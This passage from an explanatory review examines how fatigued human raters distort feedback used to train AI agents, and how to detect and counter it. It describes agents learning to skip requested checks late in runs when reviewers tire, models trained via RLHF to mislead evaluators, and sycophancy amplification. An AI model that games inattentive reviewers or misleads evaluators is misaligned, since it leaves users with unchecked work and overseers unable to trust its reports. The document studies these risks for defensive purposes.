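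Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that prolonged strain can shift people's preferences, which could also distort labels even when annotators are paying attention. They suggest, for example, that a strained annotator may favor responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to advice.

In their model, p₀ is the usual preference for one response, f is the share of judgments that people make in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the preference:

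average preference = p₀ + f × δ

Biased lapses fit the same equation, with f = 1 − a and δ = b − p. If a fifth of judgments come from people in the altered state, and that state raises their preference for comforting responses by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The resulting reward gap of 0.12 is small for one pair but would recur across every prompt of the same kind.

People often expect errors to cancel out in a large workforce. Errors cancel if they point in different directions, but this shift points the same way each time, so it survives even if every rater works independently. Shared conditions cause a further problem. Raters who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same material may have correlated judgments, which makes a large group less informative than it seems:

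effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis. Their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators who compare model responses. Their most direct prediction is that a rater will prefer validating responses more strongly as exposure to distressing content increases, but testing it requires records that companies keep private.

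They therefore propose auditing the trained models with 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety questions. For each prompt, auditors would collect at least five responses and measure features such as how early validation appears and how much advice follows it. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern should be strong for the emotional prompts and near normal for the neutral ones. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model.

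A positive result would still not establish the cause, because a company may have deliberately trained its model to sound warm. The planned pilot also involves a model whose preference ratings came partly from GPT-4o, another AI model. If an AI judge learned a bias in its own training, its ratings can pass that bias on without a tired human rater.

### From a reward gap to a changed agent

Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps an agent close to its starting behavior during training. For two outputs to the same prompt, an ideal training procedure gives

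new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / λ)

Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to produce a better and a worse output, attentive people prefer the better one 70 percent of the time, and λ is 0.25. Labels of different quality then lead to very different agents:

| Labels | Observed preference for the better output | How often the trained agent produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attentive | 70% | 97% |
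| Random lapses, a = 0.4 | 58% | 78% |
| Biased lapses, a = 0.4, b = 0.2 | 40% | 16% |

In the last case, annotators still choose the better output in two of every five comparisons, but the agent produces it only about one time in six. A stronger penalty would make the agent follow the labels less closely, whether they are right or wrong.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains more generally when training strengthens an unwanted behavior, in this case sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Light training makes the behavior more common if responses that show it receive higher rewards, on average, than responses that don't. The size of the change also depends on the factor q × (1 − q), where q is the probability that the original model shows the behavior. The change is small if the original model almost never agrees with a false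 belief, because there are few such responses for training to reward.

Under stronger training, the average reward gap can be misleading, because a few agreeable responses with extremely high rewards can dominate even if most agreeable responses score poorly. In computational experiments covering several models, datasets and ways of introducing bias, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and predicted the direction in which behavior changed. This is good evidence that biased rewards change behavior, but it doesn't show that tired annotators are a source of such bias.

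### Shortcuts late in a long run

A reviewer's attention can also vary with a step's position in an agent run. In the code-review experiment, people found one of the two planted errors less often in the last file than in the first. A simple calculation shows when such a decline would reward an agent for behaving worse late in a run.

Suppose a run has 200 steps, and at any step the agent can take a shortcut, such as leaving out a check that the user asked for. The shortcut gains 0.3 in reward because the work looks finished sooner, and it costs 1 if the reviewer notices. The chance that the reviewer notices at step k is

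chance of notice = 0.9 × e^(−k/100)

and the expected gain is 0.3 minus this chance.

| Step | Chance of notice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.59 |
| 50 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 110 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.12 | +0.18 |

The shortcut becomes worthwhile at about step 110. If the policy can distinguish early steps from late ones, training will discourage the shortcut in the first half of the run and encourage it toward the end. An agent built on a language model can usually do this because its record of the task grows as it works. It can learn this pattern without knowing that a reviewer exists or intending to mislead anyone, because training makes rewarded actions more common.

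If the policy can't distinguish early steps from late ones, training depends only on the reviewer's average chance of noticing the shortcut. Over 200 steps, that average is 0.39, so the shortcut loses 0.09 per use on average and training discourages it at every step. In runs longer than about 280 steps, the average falls below 0.3, and training would encourage the shortcut at every step, including early ones where the reviewer would usually catch it.

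The result depends on an invented chance of being noticed, which resets with each run and falls very low. In the code-review experiment, reviewers still found the error 36 percent of the time when it was in the last file. At that rate, the shortcut would lose reward in either position. The example also assumes that shortcuts are equally available and valuable throughout, that nobody discovers them later, and that no automatic test catches them. If the penalty for being noticed were 3 instead of 1, the shortcut would not gain reward until step 220, after the run had ended.

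Another assumption is that the penalty applies to the step that caused it. Many reviewers give one verdict on the whole run, so a bad verdict lowers the reward for every step, good or bad. Late shortcuts would still lead to fewer bad verdicts than early ones, but the algorithm would need many more runs to detect the difference.

People may also remember the end of a run best. One of Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers gives each step 10 percent less weight than the step after it, so a step ten places before the last counts only 35 percent as much. With a teacher like this, shortcuts would be most rewarding early in the run. Uneven attention creates an incentive to take shortcuts wherever attention is lowest, which need not be at the end.

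### The approval feedback loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a reviewer's attention and an agent's behavior could affect each other. A tired user quickly approves plans that read smoothly. If developers count those approvals as success and train on them, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users then have even less reason to look closely, so their next approvals are even less informative.

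This can happen without the developers intending it, whenever they reward approval but need correct work that somebody has examined. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't test the loop in an experiment.

They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan, which demands more attention. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which may be a sign that people are adapting.

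Another objection is that training on human preferences will correct the problem, because users can give low ratings to output that undermines their judgment. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this works only if users recognize such output, and that people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less skeptical. They conclude that developers should check approvals against an independent measure of how well people review.

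The loop occurs only if long use makes users less careful, developers train on those users' approvals, this training makes output easier to approve without improving it as much, and such output weakens review further. Experiments have tested the third condition most directly.

### Do trained models become harder to judge?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people could judge a language model's work before and after the model was trained with human feedback. In one task, the model answered questions about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

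The time limits applied only to these evaluators, not to the training rewards. For the question task, one reward model learned from judgments people made without a time limit, and the other learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

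| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Reduced effort doesn't explain the errors, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They seem to have stayed as attentive while the outputs became harder to judge.

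As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The team concluded that flawed rewards had caused the problem.

Later work cast doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the original code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The program also cut the passages so short that in roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. It cut short about a third of the programming problems as well.

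Chandna and colleagues then reran the question task with the ChatbotArena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

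The original team replied that the limits were part of the design, since real judges often can't check long sources. But the published paper doesn't describe these limits, and readers had reason to think the setup was typical. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. The measured rise in evaluators' errors therefore stands, but it is weak evidence that standard training causes such a rise.

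The flawed setup is still informative about inattention, because a reward model that never sees the passage resembles a trainer who never reads it and prefers whatever sounds right. Training against that reward made answers no more accurate but more convincing to people who did have the passage. Once the reward could depend on the facts, training improved accuracy instead. The comparison is imperfect because the model being trained usually lacked the facts too, whereas an agent with a careless reviewer can often still do the job properly.

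Evidence for the other parts of the loop is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports and research on other kinds of automation as evidence that users become less careful, but studies of people reviewing agents give mixed results. They also cite guides that tell developers to track how often users disapprove of an agent's work, but developers can track approvals without training on them. Shapira and colleagues mention a stronger example, in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behavior to giving too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people, and distinguish this from training on paid annotators' judgments. Approvals of an agent's actions come from users, so this part of the loop is more plausible for agents than the question-answering experiment alone suggests.

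The clearer interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident when they missed an error, but the researchers designed that interface themselves rather than having it emerge from training on approvals. None of these studies trained one agent on approvals from tired reviewers and another on approvals from rested ones, then compared how hard each agent's mistakes were to catch.

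## How to detect falling attention in feedback data

To compare feedback from tired and rested raters, a researcher first has to know which raters were tired. A decline in label quality isn't enough to show this, because over the same hours the agent improves, raters gain practice, the mix of tasks changes, and some raters leave. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the same data, and collecting more of the same data won't distinguish between them.

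### Separating time from the agent's progress

A regression can divide a change in accuracy among its possible causes:

log-odds of a correct judgment = rater + item + policy version + β × time on task

The rater term is a person's usual accuracy, and including it keeps the departure of weak raters from looking like improvement. The policy version term is how hard that version's behavior is to judge, and the item term is how much harder or easier one run is to judge than others from the same version. The coefficient β is the change with each hour of work, so a negative β means accuracy declines.

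In live training, raters see only the early agent in the first hour and only the improved agent in the second. The regression then can't separate β from the policy version term. Suppose raters catch 90 percent of faults in the first hour and 75 percent in the second. Two very different causes would produce these figures:

| Cause of the decline | Live order, hour 1 → hour 2 | Random order, hour 1 → hour 2 |
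|---|---|---|
| The improved agent's faults are harder to see | 90% → 75% | 82.5% → 82.5% |
| Raters become less careful | 90% → 75% | 90% → 75% |

Researchers can tell whether a change in feedback comes from the agent or the raters only if raters see old and new behavior in random order. Each hour then contains the same mixture of agent versions, so any remaining change must come from the raters.

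Researchers can run a full test only after training ends, by showing raters recordings from every stage in random order. During training, they can run a partial test by mixing saved recordings of the early agent into later hours and checking whether raters judge them as before. The partial test works best for behavior that is clearly right or wrong, because raters who have grown used to better behavior may rate clumsy behavior lower, as the virtual-dog experiment suggests.

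Random order doesn't separate fatigue from practice, since both build up with time on task. If practice adds 5 points of accuracy and fatigue removes 5, β is zero. Breaks help separate the two, because a rater recovers from fatigue during a break but keeps what they have learned. The regression needs one term for time since the last break and another for total experience.

### Planted errors

The regression also requires a record of which judgments were correct. Planted errors provide this because the researcher knows where the faults are. If the researcher also includes runs known to be sound, they can measure both a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and use these to calculate the rater's sensitivity and criterion.

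Planted errors measure attention only to similar errors, so very easy ones can miss a decline in care. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels from online workers. They found nine annotators who passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

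Some of those declines could be luck. Each annotator gave 200 answers, and about seven in every thousand people with a steady 90 percent accuracy would show a drop that large by chance. The nine cases are therefore weaker evidence if the researchers searched through many annotators to find them.

The placement of known-answer items also matters. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, used such items to predict whether each of 49 workers would judge the next web page correctly. They compared putting all the items at the start with spreading some of them through the work. With 15 items per worker, spreading them raised prediction accuracy from 56.1 to 58.6 percent. With 25 items, the difference almost vanished. Spreading helped most with workers whose pattern of errors changed over time, and some checks have to come late in the work to detect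 a late decline.

### Repeated items

Showing a rater the same item twice can reveal inconsistency without requiring a known answer. Suppose an attentive rater picks the better of two outputs 90 percent of the time and guesses at random during lapses. With full attention, the rater's two choices match 82 percent of the time. If the rater is attentive for only 60 percent of showings, they match 62 percent of the time.

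Attentive raters also contradict themselves on close calls, so researchers need to compare how often a rater's repeated answers disagree early in a session with how often they disagree late in it. Both showings of an item need to fall in the same part of the session, because a mismatch between an early and a late answer doesn't show which one was careless. The showings also need to be far enough apart that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) treats repeated answers as independent evidence only if many other items come between them.

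Repeating comparisons to check a rater's consistency can miss shortcuts. A rater who always clicks the left-hand output is perfectly consistent if the layout stays the same, but contradicts themselves every time if the researcher swaps the sides. Swapping doesn't expose a rater who always picks the longer output, because they make the same choice in either layout.

### Agreement between raters

Agreement is cheap to measure wherever several people judge the same items, and it falls if they start guessing independently. It fails when raters share a shortcut. Suppose two raters each judge correctly 90 percent of the time when attentive, and the longer output is the better one in half of all pairs:

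| Attention rate of both raters | Accuracy | Agreement if lapses are random guesses | Agreement if lapses favor the longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 51% | 83% |

In the last row, the raters examine only one pair in five and are barely more accurate than chance, yet they agree with one another slightly more than they did with full attention. Raters who work the same shift could reach this state together. Anyone who stayed attentive would then disagree with the majority and look careless. Jung and Lease warn that comparing workers with one another can't guard against collusion or a bias the whole crowd shares. Such comparisons are also hard to use while work is in progress, since the other raters may not have reached the item yet.

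Agreement between raters can fall without a lapse in attention, as when one rater's idea of a category shifts. Agreement measured over a whole dataset can also hide a decline. In the Setswana tweet project of Abdulmumin and colleagues, overall kappa was 0.76, which counts as excellent on a common scale, even though agreement fell steeply between batches.

### Runs of identical labels and review time

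Long runs of one label can be a sign that a rater keeps pressing the same key. Abdulmumin and colleagues treated runs of five or more as a tentative sign of this, and found more of them in the later batches. But such runs also occur by chance. If 43 percent of a rater's labels are neutral, a run of neutral labels reaches five about 3 percent of the time. If 60 percent are neutral, this rises to about 13 percent. A fairer test is to shuffle the rater's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. This assumes that the items came in random order.

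If the better output is equally likely to be on either side, you can't tell random clicking from attentive rating by how many times in a row a rater picks the same side. The average is two in both cases.

Review time seems a more direct measure, but the right amount of time depends on the item. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2016) studied workers who decided whether a web page matched a name in a news article. Among workers in India, judgments were generally best when they took between 80 and 600 seconds. But the most precise judgments about a page on Switzerland took 5 to 20 seconds, so a rule that discarded judgments made in under 80 seconds would have removed them.

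The researchers found 13 matching pages with more than ten judgments each. Slower workers were significantly more accurate on three and significantly less accurate on two. Opening the page helps a worker judge an ambiguous name such as "Southern Avenue", but a worker who spends a long time on an obvious match may be confused or away from the screen.

Venanzi and colleagues therefore gave each item its own time window, which their program estimates from the data. The program also gives each worker a probability of making a genuine attempt, much like the attention rate a. A genuine attempt falls inside the window, and its answer depends on the worker's skill, whereas any other answer is unrelated to the item. This separates careless workers from those who try but lack skill, and the resulting labels were up to 11 percent more accurate than those from competing methods. But each worker's probability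 stays constant, so the program can't detect when a worker becomes careless.

### Models in which accuracy changes

Other models treat a rater's accuracy as a hidden quantity that moves over time. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, estimated it in order to decide whom to ask for the next label. The hidden state follows a random walk:

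state now = previous state + random change

Their program, a particle filter, keeps many guesses about each annotator's accuracy and gives each guess a weight. It shifts each guess slightly at random before every label, because the annotator's accuracy may have changed. After the label, it raises the weight of the guesses that predicted the result well.

In a simplified example, three guesses at an annotator's accuracy, 90, 75 and 60 percent, have equal weights, so the estimate is 75 percent. The annotator then makes an error on an item with a known answer. The probability of that error is 0.10 under the first guess, 0.25 under the second and 0.40 under the third, so the weights become 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the estimate falls to 69 percent.

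Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracks accuracy well when it uses other annotators' labels instead of known answers. These labels are weaker evidence than known answers. If they make it 80 percent likely that the annotator was wrong, the estimate in the example falls only to 72 percent. The method also has the same weakness as measuring agreement, because if most annotators share a shortcut, the estimate will fall for the one who doesn't.

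Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, object that Donmez's team relied entirely on simulation and assumed the same kind of drift for everyone. They let each worker have a separate pattern:

xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + random change

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−xₜ)

Here xₜ is the worker's state at item t, c shifts it up or down, and φ sets how strongly it depends on the previous state. The random walk is the special case where c is 0 and φ is 1. A negative φ fits a worker who alternates between right and wrong answers, and a positive φ fits one who improves steadily, even if both are right half the time.

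The researchers tested this method on 63 people who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. For most of them, it was better than their average accuracy so far at predicting whether their next label would be correct. The test required the correct answers for all the items they had already labeled, which a developer who is paying for labels doesn't have.

The equation also limits the kinds of decline it can describe. If φ is between −1 and 1, accuracy settles at a fixed level, where x equals c / (1 − φ). With c at 0.1 and φ at 0.9, that level is 73 percent. A worker who starts at 95 percent declines toward that level and stays there, while one who starts at 27 percent improves toward it. The equation would need more terms to describe fatigue that builds up until a break.

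A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of errors a person makes. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* tracks the probability that a person will give each possible answer for each true category. The method goes through the labels in order, then works backward, using later answers to revise earlier estimates, so it suits an audit after the work is done. The researchers applied it to scores from volunteers who rated possible supernovae (exploding stars) as unlikely, possible or very likely.

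One volunteer who had classified more than 20,000 images gradually stopped using "very likely", both for real supernovae and for other objects. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a stricter criterion than a loss of sensitivity. Another volunteer's answers changed abruptly and later returned to roughly the earlier pattern. The paper cautions that small fluctuations may come from easy items, and that even a lasting change could reflect a change in the information shown to volunteers. It gives no evidence that fatigue caused either change.

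Recent work uses neural networks in place of a fixed equation. Mou and colleagues trained one to either label an image itself or hand it to a person whose accuracy drifts. With a simulated copy of one declining CIFAR-10H annotator, accounting for drift raised the combined accuracy of the person and the network from 90.4 to 93.7 percent. Combined accuracy was still 93.3 percent when the network received no information about the annotator's recent answers, so most of the gain came from having learned the annotator's decline in advance. A developer wouldn't know that pattern for a new rater. The network also receives the person's results only on images it hands over, so if it stops handing them over, it can't detect a recovery.

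A model can likewise appear to confirm a decline in attention that its designers put into the data. Tu and colleagues simulated answers using an assumed rise and fall in attention, then showed that a model with the same assumption labeled the items more accurately. On one set of bird images, accuracy rose from 85.1 to 87.6 percent. Models fitted to real answers can estimate when accuracy changed, but explaining why still requires random item order, breaks and questions with known answers.

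### How many planted errors a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raters who catch 90 percent of planted errors when fresh catch only 75 percent after two hours. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test), with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. These correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard deviations. The number needed in each condition is approximately

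n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.75)² ≈ 97

A slightly more careful formula gives 100 in each condition, so the study needs about 200 planted errors in total. Detecting a smaller decline, from 90 to 85 percent, would require about 680 in each condition.

The calculation assumes that every judgment is independent, but judgments by the same rater tend to be correlated. If each rater works in only one condition and judges ten planted errors, a correlation of 0.05 between those judgments raises the number needed by 45 percent, to about 145 judgments per condition. Testing the same raters fresh and tired removes stable differences between them from the comparison, although they may still decline by different amounts. Reusing a few planted errors many times creates a similar problem, because the result depends on how hard those few are to spot.

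Detecting falling attention in one person would take about 100 planted errors early and 100 late. The workers Jung and colleagues studied averaged only 163 labels each. Planted errors are therefore more practical for measuring a group than for judging an individual.

If one agent run in a hundred is naturally faulty, planting 200 faulty runs among 2,000 ordinary ones also raises the share of faulty runs from 1 to 10 percent. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, so raters in this study would probably catch a larger share of faults than they do in ordinary work. Keeping faults at 1 percent would require about 20,000 runs, even if every faulty one were planted. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 667 hours.

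Researchers who accept a higher share of faults should at least keep it the same early and late, because a change in it could look like a change in attention. Raters may also learn to recognize planted errors, or look harder because they expect a test. If the agent acts on approval, a planted action must be harmless in case a rater approves it. Developers have to remove the planted runs before training so that the agent doesn't learn from the ones raters missed.

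### Records to keep

None of these analyses is possible if a dataset contains only items and labels, and the missing details are hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Order in which each rater saw the items | Separates early from late judgments and reveals runs |
| Times when the item appeared and the rater answered | Gives review time for comparison with other raters on that item |
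| Start and end of each break | Separates fatigue from practice |
| Rater | Allows comparison of each person with themselves and shows who left |
| Policy version | Separates the agent's progress from time on task |
| Item, and its layout on the screen | Identifies repeats and raters who always choose one side |
| Mark for planted errors | Supplies known answers and allows their removal before training |

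The log should record breaks separately because a long gap between two answers could be a rest, a difficult item or a phone call. It should also include items that a rater opened but never answered. Otherwise, it won't show when raters gave up.

Abdulmumin and colleagues used software that recorded the exact time of each label, who gave it and who had been assigned each tweet. They could therefore compare changes in agreement against speed, runs and the university calendar. They released the timestamps with the dataset, so others can test different explanations.

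Such records can also harm the people they describe. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use a record of a worker's correctness to monitor them, and they recommend restricting its use. The regression can use a code for each rater instead of a name, but in a team of three it would still be easy to work out who each rater is.

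## Ways to keep feedback reliable

A developer who notices trainers' attention falling can give them breaks, ask them fewer questions, pass some of the work to someone else, or give their later labels less weight. Researchers have tried breaks with paid workers, but they have tested several of the other remedies only on simulated trainers.

### Breaks and diversions

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at least an hour of one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, merging database entries, or identifying the subject of an image. Some workers had no breaks, while others occasionally got a comic to read or a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds. Each combination of task and break had 30 workers, and the researchers adjusted the pay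 so that nobody lost money by taking breaks.

Workers could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers treated staying longer as a sign of engagement. On the usual reading of their regression, the average worker completed about this many items:

| Task | No breaks | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging database entries | 13 | 17 (not significant) | 36 |
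| Identifying images | 48 | 22 | 71 (not significant) |

The comic helped with the two tasks that required reading and judgment. The game led people to quit the image task, perhaps because each image took only a moment and the game interrupted their rhythm.

Workers given breaks were slightly faster and slightly more accurate on items with known answers, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Breaks may also have kept less careful workers from quitting. In that case, individuals could have become more accurate while the group average barely changed.

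In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) tested longer diversions on the same kinds of task. According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the study, every ten minutes or so, workers could play a dice game or read the next part of a story, or skip the diversion. Both diversions raised retention by about 20 percent on the Wikipedia task, but only the story helped with merging entries. On the image task, retention was lower at first and higher later. Accuracy didn't change on any task.

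Breaks in crowd work therefore seem to affect how long people stay more than how well they judge. Mackworth's observers, by contrast, recovered completely after half an hour of rest. They had to keep watching until the experimenter let them stop, whereas crowd workers who get tired can pause or leave. A robot operator in a two-hour training session is more like Mackworth's observers, so a break is more likely to improve the operator's feedback. The only drawback is the lost time, as long as the robot also stops learning during the break.

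### Asking only when the answer matters

A trainer who answers fewer questions has less chance to tire, but the agent then has to learn more from each answer. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied this trade-off with an advice budget, a fixed number of times that a teacher may tell a student which action to take. Both were programs. The teacher had already mastered the task, and the student was learning it by trial and error.

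Their simplest teacher spends its whole budget at the start, when the student knows least. A better one saves advice for situations where the choice of action matters. It measures the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = highest Q − lowest Q

where Q is the total future reward the teacher expects from each available action. If Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and its moves are worth 1,200 and 1,190 points, the importance is 10. If a ghost is near and one move is worth 1,200 points but another only 900, the importance is 300. The teacher gives advice only when importance reaches a chosen threshold.

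Advice in an important situation is still wasted if the student was about to do the right thing. Torrey and Taylor therefore tried having the student announce its next action, so the teacher could give advice only when that action was a mistake. When the student didn't announce its actions, another version of the teacher tried to predict them from the student's past behavior.

Over the student's 1,000 training games of Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Correcting mistakes worked best. Predicting mistakes worked equally well for students with a simple view of the game, even though only 79 percent of the predictions were right. For students with a more detailed view, giving all the advice at the start was no better than giving none, and the best mistake-correcting teacher spread its advice over about 100 games. The differences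 were smaller in an easier driving task.

These comparisons slightly favor the selective teachers, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds and reported the best one for each pair of teacher and student. A designer with a human trainer couldn't repeat the training ten times to find the best threshold. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the choice of teacher also matters, and that a program's average score was not enough to identify a good one. It helped to consider how much the program's scores varied relative to that average.

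Advice budgets also leave out the effort of monitoring, which matters when the teacher is a person. The software teacher gives advice rarely but examines every situation to decide whether to give it. A person who did the same would give little advice while watching constantly, which is close to a laboratory vigilance task.

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* measured how many situations a teacher must examine, using software teachers in Pac-Man. A teacher that watched throughout and corrected important mistakes had to examine about 72,400 situations before its advice budget ran out. When students decided when to ask for help, even the most demanding method required the teacher to examine only about 6,400, but students learned less. After 200 games of teaching, students whose teacher watched throughout averaged 3,056 points, and no other method in that comparison exceeded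 2,688.

In a combination of the two approaches, the student asked the teacher to look whenever it estimated that a situation was important, and the teacher then decided whether to correct the student. Students learned about as well as under constant watching, but the teacher examined only 11 percent fewer situations (about 64,700). Teaching also lasted for 140 games, compared with 90 under constant watching. (The paper also gives the second figure as 50, which seems to be the difference between the two.) The number of interruptions may matter most to someone already sitting in a self-driving car, while an expert who visits a laboratory would prefer a shorter session.

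An agent that decides when to ask for help can also fail to detect gaps in what it has learned. In one test, student agents first practiced Pac-Man without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts for extra points. When they moved to the full game, they never learned to use the pellets on their own, but improved quickly with a teacher. Asking for help in unfamiliar situations worked better here than in the other tests, because situations near a power pellet looked new.

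In an approval request, as in mistake correction, the agent announces an action and the person objects if it is wrong. The results suggest limiting these requests to actions that are consequential and likely to be mistaken. However, none of these experiments included a teacher whose judgment got worse as they gave more answers, so the results show how to allocate a limited number of answers but not how many a person can give.

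### Sending fewer cases to a tiring expert

In learning to defer, an AI model labels some items itself and hands the rest to a person. Most such systems assume the person is equally accurate all day. FALCON, a method by Zhang and colleagues, instead accounts for fatigue. Its simulated experts improve briefly and then decline.

The person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up. After n cases, it then follows

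accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k × (n − midpoint)))

where k sets how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's example settings, accuracy climbs from 90 to 100 percent during the warm-up and later falls toward 70 percent. If a session has 200 cases, the person is right 98 percent of the time after 50 cases, 85 percent after 75 and 72 percent after 100.

Suppose the AI model is 80 percent likely to label an image correctly. Handing the image to a person makes sense after they have judged 50 cases but not after 100, when fatigue has made them less accurate than the model. Sending the person an easy image early also tires them, which makes them less accurate on a harder image later. FALCON therefore uses reinforcement learning over whole sessions. It receives a reward for each correct final label, and its inputs include the number of cases the person has already judged.

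The designer also sets limits on the person's workload. To give the person about 60 percent of the images, for example, the designer sets a lower limit of 55 percent and an upper limit of 65. Training then maximizes

accuracy − λᵤ × (excess over the upper limit) − λₗ × (shortfall below the lower limit)

If the program keeps breaking a limit, the matching penalty, λᵤ or λₗ, grows until the program stops breaking it. The lower limit prevents the program from leaving the person out.

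Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They measured average accuracy across every possible division of work between the person and the AI model. FALCON beat the best competing method by between 0.9 and 3 percentage points. On the everyday objects, the size of its advantage depended on how fast the expert declined:

| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best competing method |
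|---|---|---|
| Stays highly accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Declines gradually | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Declines rapidly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

Researchers had trained each method on the same pattern of decline it faced in the test. FALCON kept its lead when they tested it on patterns it hadn't specifically trained on.

These experiments simulated fatigue using a program that gave the right answer with the probability set by the curve and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. One test used a decline from a 1997 study, in which mammogram readers' detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings, but the researchers applied it to simulated answers about colon tissue. The much larger study of 360 breast-screening readers found no significant fall in the share of cancers they detected, and if an expert's accuracy stays that steady, FALCON would help little.

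The simulation also treats every image as equally hard and tiring for the person. In practice, images that are hard for the AI model may also be hard for people, and hard images may tire people more than easy ones. FALCON's experts never recover during a session, so the program can protect them only by asking less and can't learn when to suggest a break.

### Experts who decline in different ways

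Mou and colleagues built a program that learns from a record of past answers how an expert's accuracy changes, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve.

A fixed curve is risky because real annotators' accuracy doesn't always change in the same way. Mou's team chose three of the online workers who had each labeled 200 images for CIFAR-10H. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply. Another's accuracy briefly dropped to about 15 percent and then returned to its earlier level. The third improved early on, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. FALCON's curve could roughly describe the first worker, but it can't represent a recovery.

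Such declines were also rare. Only 18 of the 2,571 annotators lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their work. If everyone had the group's average accuracy of 95 percent, luck alone would produce one or two such drops, so some of the declines were probably real. But a system designed for steep fatigue would have done little for the other 99 percent of annotators.

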